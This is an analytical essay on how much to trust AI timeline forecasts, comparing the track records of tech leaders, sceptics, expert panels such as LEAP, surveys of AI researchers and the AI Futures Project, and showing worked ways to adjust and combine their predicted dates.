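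A much larger study tried to avoid hand-picking. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt) extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's posts between 2022 and 2026 and found more of them right than wrong, which is good evidence that he is not simply a crank. But a count like this credits easy and hard claims equally, and it may credit a writer 50 times for making the same correct point in 50 posts. It also has to leave out claims that nobody can test. For example, Marcus has warned of a potential AI bubble since 2023 (Fortune, 2025), but without a date, any future crash would seem to prove him right.

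Ed Zitron, a writer more hostile to the industry than Marcus, shows how badly a sceptic can do. In November 2024, he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, compares this claim with Meta's accounts. Revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Growth in operating profit slowed from 48% in 2024 to 10% in the first half of 2026, which gives some support to Zitron's worries but not to the word "dying". The claim also has no deadline, so he can repeat it every year.

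Keenable's two examples of failed pessimistic predictions come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who underestimated chess computers in the 1960s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to Keenable, Brooks expected the era of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, to end by 2020. Brooks actually predicted, in 2018, that the popular press would start to run stories saying the era was over. He has published a review of his predictions every January since, with the original wording and dates, which makes it easy to catch misstatements of them. None of the leaders discussed here does anything similar.

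### Predictions since 1958

Experts missed their predicted dates long before Musk did. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. They expected a computer to become world chess champion, to discover and prove an important new theorem, and to write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

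IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would do so within ten. When a computer first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, but mathematicians who consider that too minor can choose one of the results of 2026 instead. Simon and Newell were wrong about the timing of both achievements but right that computers would accomplish them. Their prediction about psychology was wrong in both timing and direction, since most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

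In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Because this gap stayed similar for decades, the field as a whole had a slippage close to 1, even though different people were making the predictions. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed.

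Armstrong and Sotala's result was a good reason to distrust anyone who predicted AGI "in 20 years". It can't show that AGI will always be 20 years away, because an event can still happen after a long run of failed predictions. People had predicted a computer chess champion for decades before Deep Blue won.

### What a poor record justifies

A listener can use past delays to adjust a new date. In December 2015 Musk expected full autonomy in two years, but Tesla took more than ten to run driverless cars in one city, over five times as long. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any person within about 21 months. If Marcus is right that this still hasn't happened, it has taken at least 1.5 times as long as Musk predicted. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman digital AI within 16 months. Multiplying those 16 months by 1.5 moves the date to the second half of 2028, and multiplying them by five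 moves it to 2033.

That range is wide because the two delays come from different technologies. A self-driving car has to be safe enough for public roads, whereas a company can release software that makes mistakes. The smaller multiplier is probably the better guide, but it is only a minimum. Amodei's forecast about computer code took two to three times as long to come true as he had said, which falls between the two multipliers.

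Past delays are a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast's direction than its timing. Musk, Hinton, and Simon and Newell all missed dates for things that AI later did, wholly or in part. But these cases are famous, and people may have forgotten predictions about technologies that never worked. Wider agreement doesn't prove a direction right either. Longterm Wiki counts Musk's warnings about AI from 2014 among his successes because many researchers now share the concern, but the disaster he warned of hasn't happened.

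Musk said at the end of his conversation with Fink that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". Anyone who uses his predicted dates to plan a budget or a career should treat them as the earliest plausible ones.

A track record is only a starting point, and evidence about the new claim can outweigh it. Suppose a leader has met one in ten deadlines, so a listener gives the next one a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Then an independent tester publishes a result that is nine times as likely if the leader will meet the deadline as if the leader will miss it. The odds become 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

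The evidence on Musk's claim for 2027 is mixed. AI has disproved the unit distance conjecture and settled other problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which few people expected when Musk spoke to Tangen in 2024. But all six recent models that Epoch AI tried on its own work fell short of its standard for employees. That work is all digital, so it falls under Musk's "anything digital", and Epoch can give the same tasks to the models available in December 2027.

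## How much weight should expert forecasts carry?

Musk's record helps a listener adjust the dates he predicts, but people with less commercial interest in AI are also worth consulting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has collected their views since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They answer alongside about 1,400 members of the public and 60 *superforecasters*, people selected for consistently accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Some of the experts do have a commercial interest, since 20 of those from industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

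*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the project of the same name, describes monthly surveys meant to map the full range of opinion. Panellists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasons in writing. Data such as benchmark scores will settle most of the questions. There is no such data for AGI, so the institute asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that it exists.

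Forecasts of how other people will vote are easy to mistake for probabilities. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two numbers can be very different. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

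### What the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI system that

- anyone can buy;
- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their peers, by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
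- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a very demanding definition. An AI that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre film editor would fail it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

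News reports tend to quote the 2050 without the condition. To get the overall chance for a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%;
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%;
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057, not 2050. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

On average, the experts on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both groups had raised their estimates, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

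### What Hassabis, Legg and the AI Futures Project expect

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes Hassabis's proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

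Hassabis added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Whether his date has moved earlier depends on the starting point. Early in 2025 he told the newsletter Big Technology that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or early 2028 to early 2030. The middle of his latest range is about three months later than the middle of that one, a slippage of about 0.1 over 21 months. In between, he said five to ten years in August 2025 and four years or less in May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Measured from August 2025, his forecast has moved more than a year earlier.

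On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance, provisionally 65%, of arriving before 2028, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. He had kept his estimate at 50% by 2028 for 12 years, so this is a real change of mind.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both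 forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Their main evidence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

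They then extended several trends to estimate when AI would reach the level of a superhuman researcher, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, gave February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The November forecast therefore depends heavily on one report with wide uncertainty.

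### Different definitions or different beliefs?

| Who | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | AI that can do the mental work people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
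| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Legg's forecast differs from the panel's partly because his milestone is easier. The two forecasts are compatible, but only if AI takes many years to go from matching typical people in 2027 to beating nearly all professionals in every office job.

Hassabis's definition is harder to compare with the panel's. It requires a system to derive general relativity from the physics of 1911, which almost none of the professionals the panel had in mind could do, but it includes no condition on price or on performance across every occupation.

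Definitions can't explain the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. The project's milestone demands more ability, since an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all of them. Yet the project gives its milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give theirs about 20% by 2039. The panel's other conditions could account for some delay, because a company might keep the system to itself or charge too much for it, or AI might still fall short in one occupation. It is hard to see how these would add more than a decade.

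Some of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The rest is real disagreement, mainly about what happens once AI is good at programming. The panel's median expert sees an even chance that by 2030 an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, but doesn't expect AGI until two decades later. The project's forecasters think an AI this capable would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. AI researchers have long been divided on this argument. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

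### How wording changes the answer

For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked different groups nearly the same question in two ways.

In one group's combined forecast, the chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers reached 50% in 2047. Another group forecast the same for every *occupation*, and the chance reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

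Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' forecasts differed, but a similar gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. The second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Also, only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A subtler change also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others estimated the chance for fixed years, such as 20 years from the survey. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

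In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander offers a plausible explanation for why small cues have large effects on experts' forecasts. Many of these experts build vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about the question before, so they produce an answer on the spot.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that researchers also have to use judgement when they fit a curve to each person's few answers and when they combine the curves. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure it will arrive in 2100. Averaging their dates gives 2065. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which a headline could report as "experts expect AGI by 2030".

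Survey results also depend on who responds. About 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey took part. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but they could only compare characteristics they could observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. People choose a career in AI partly because they expect the field to succeed, so this bias would remain even if every invited researcher responded.

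### How accurate have experts been?

In 2016 Grace's team asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. They had expected AI to reach the milestones for the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and for folding laundry by 2021, and both dates were too early.

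The team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents, and the forecasts proved very inaccurate. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than respondents expected and none later. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT could do five things that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. They also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

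Many answers were out of date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median predicted date moved three years later, or half a year for each year that passed. Alexander suspects that people say "about six years" to mean that a problem is hard but solvable, whatever year it is. In 2016 this happened to give accurate dates for the easier tasks, but by 2022 it no longer did.

The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. The 2016 researchers didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066, and the 2022 group said 2037, but OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI systems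 helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026 (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

The LEAP experts did better, but they disagreed widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. A forecast of 81% now has a Brier score of 0.04, and one of 30% has a score of 0.49 (lower is better). Todd, a panel member, admits giving only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

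These surprises are a biased sample, because a forecast for 2066 can already have proved too slow but can't yet have proved too fast. Forecasts with near dates are a fairer test:

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (made in 2022) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Gold-level result in July 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 (LEAP) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
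| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

The second row refers to METR's time horizons. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that record before the survey closed, with more than seven months left for further gains.

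The last five rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people. Most found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These enthusiasts' forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, much too low on revenue, and too high on programming and public concern. If the group had been swayed by hype, its forecasts should have been much too high.

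The AI Futures Project has also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. That is a respectable result for a scenario many readers took for science fiction, but it means that events took about a third longer than predicted.

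LEAP's experts have underestimated AI progress on programming tests. At the end of 2025, their median forecast was that AI would solve 33% of the hardest problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but the progress the experts expected over five years amounted to only a few problems.

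Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than experts, despite their proven skill at forecasting. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews the 2022 tournament that produced the olympiad forecasts, which had 169 participants. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did.

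In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a survey deserves more weight than any one famous expert. But even the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so we can't tell who is right about 2050 from a good record on next year's benchmarks.

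### What insiders know

The LEAP survey closed on 11 May 2026, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result. People at OpenAI must have known about the result before the public did, but most panellists answered without that knowledge. The best argument for listening to the heads of AI companies is that they see models months before anyone else, along with unpublished experimental results.

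In Todd's scoring of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about computer code fits this rule, since it took 14 to 18 months to come true. Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars don't fit it, but they fall outside the period Todd examined.

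Executives have sometimes predicted AI progress better than sceptics and survey respondents. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

A technology leader's advantage over outsiders probably shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. From an unreleased model, a leader can learn what customers will be able to buy in a few months, but not whether a method will stop working in 2029. To forecast several years ahead, a leader has to guess about obstacles nobody has met yet, just as an outsider does, and still has incentives to sound confident.

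Agreement from a leader's own staff adds little evidence if the company prefers to hire people who expect AGI soon. Working in the industry does not by itself seem to affect forecasts much. LEAP's first surveys made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff, and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the leading companies, so the surveys could easily have missed a special insight among those who see unreleased models.

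A good way to use what insiders know is to let an independent group examine it. METR tried this when it estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and its estimate changed many minds because METR doesn't sell AI models.

### Combining the forecasts

A listener who wants a single forecast has to decide how much to trust each source. Epoch AI did this for a collection of published forecasts and models. Each member of its team judged how likely each model's assumptions were to be right and how well calibrated each forecaster was, and Epoch AI used these judgements to calculate a weighted average. It warned that the sources defined advanced AI differently, so it is best to adjust the forecasts to refer to the same event before averaging them.

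Take the panel's definition of AGI and ask how likely it is by the end of 2030. None of the sources gives this number directly:

- **The panel.** A smooth curve through its dates gives roughly 3%. The panel answered before the results of the summer and autumn, and its experts have been too slow on AI before, so raise this to 10%.
- **The AI Futures Project.** Its 35–65% covers only the period before 2028, so suppose it would say 80% by the end of 2030. Its scenario ran ahead of events, and governments or companies may slow development down, so lower this to 60%.
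- **Hassabis and Legg.** Suppose they give their own versions of AGI an 80% chance by then. The panel's definition asks for more in most respects, and both men work for a company that sells AI, so lower this to 40%.

If the panel gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the combined estimate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 30%.

The adjustments and weights are judgements, so it is worth trying others. With 80% of the weight on the panel and 10% on each of the other two, the answer is 18%. With 20% on the panel and 40% on each of the other two, it is 42%. A reader could defend any figure in that range, but would have trouble defending 1% or 95%.

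Sources that rely on the same evidence should share one weight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts from several people who reconsidered their dates in November because of METR's report. With equal weights, the three sources above average 37%. Adding two commentators who had read the same report and also said 60% would raise the average to 46% without adding any evidence about AI.

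The weights can also change as forecasts fall due. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance by the end of 2027, and the panel would give it 5%. The panel starts with twice the project's weight. If the researcher arrives, we multiply each weight by the probability that its source gave to that outcome:

panel : project = 2 × 0.05 : 1 × 0.60 = 1 : 6.

If the milestone doesn't arrive, the ratio becomes 2 × 0.95 to 1 × 0.40, or almost 5 to 1 in the panel's favour. It will be hard to tell whether it has arrived, because the project defines it by what a company would rather do with its staff, and the company may not say.
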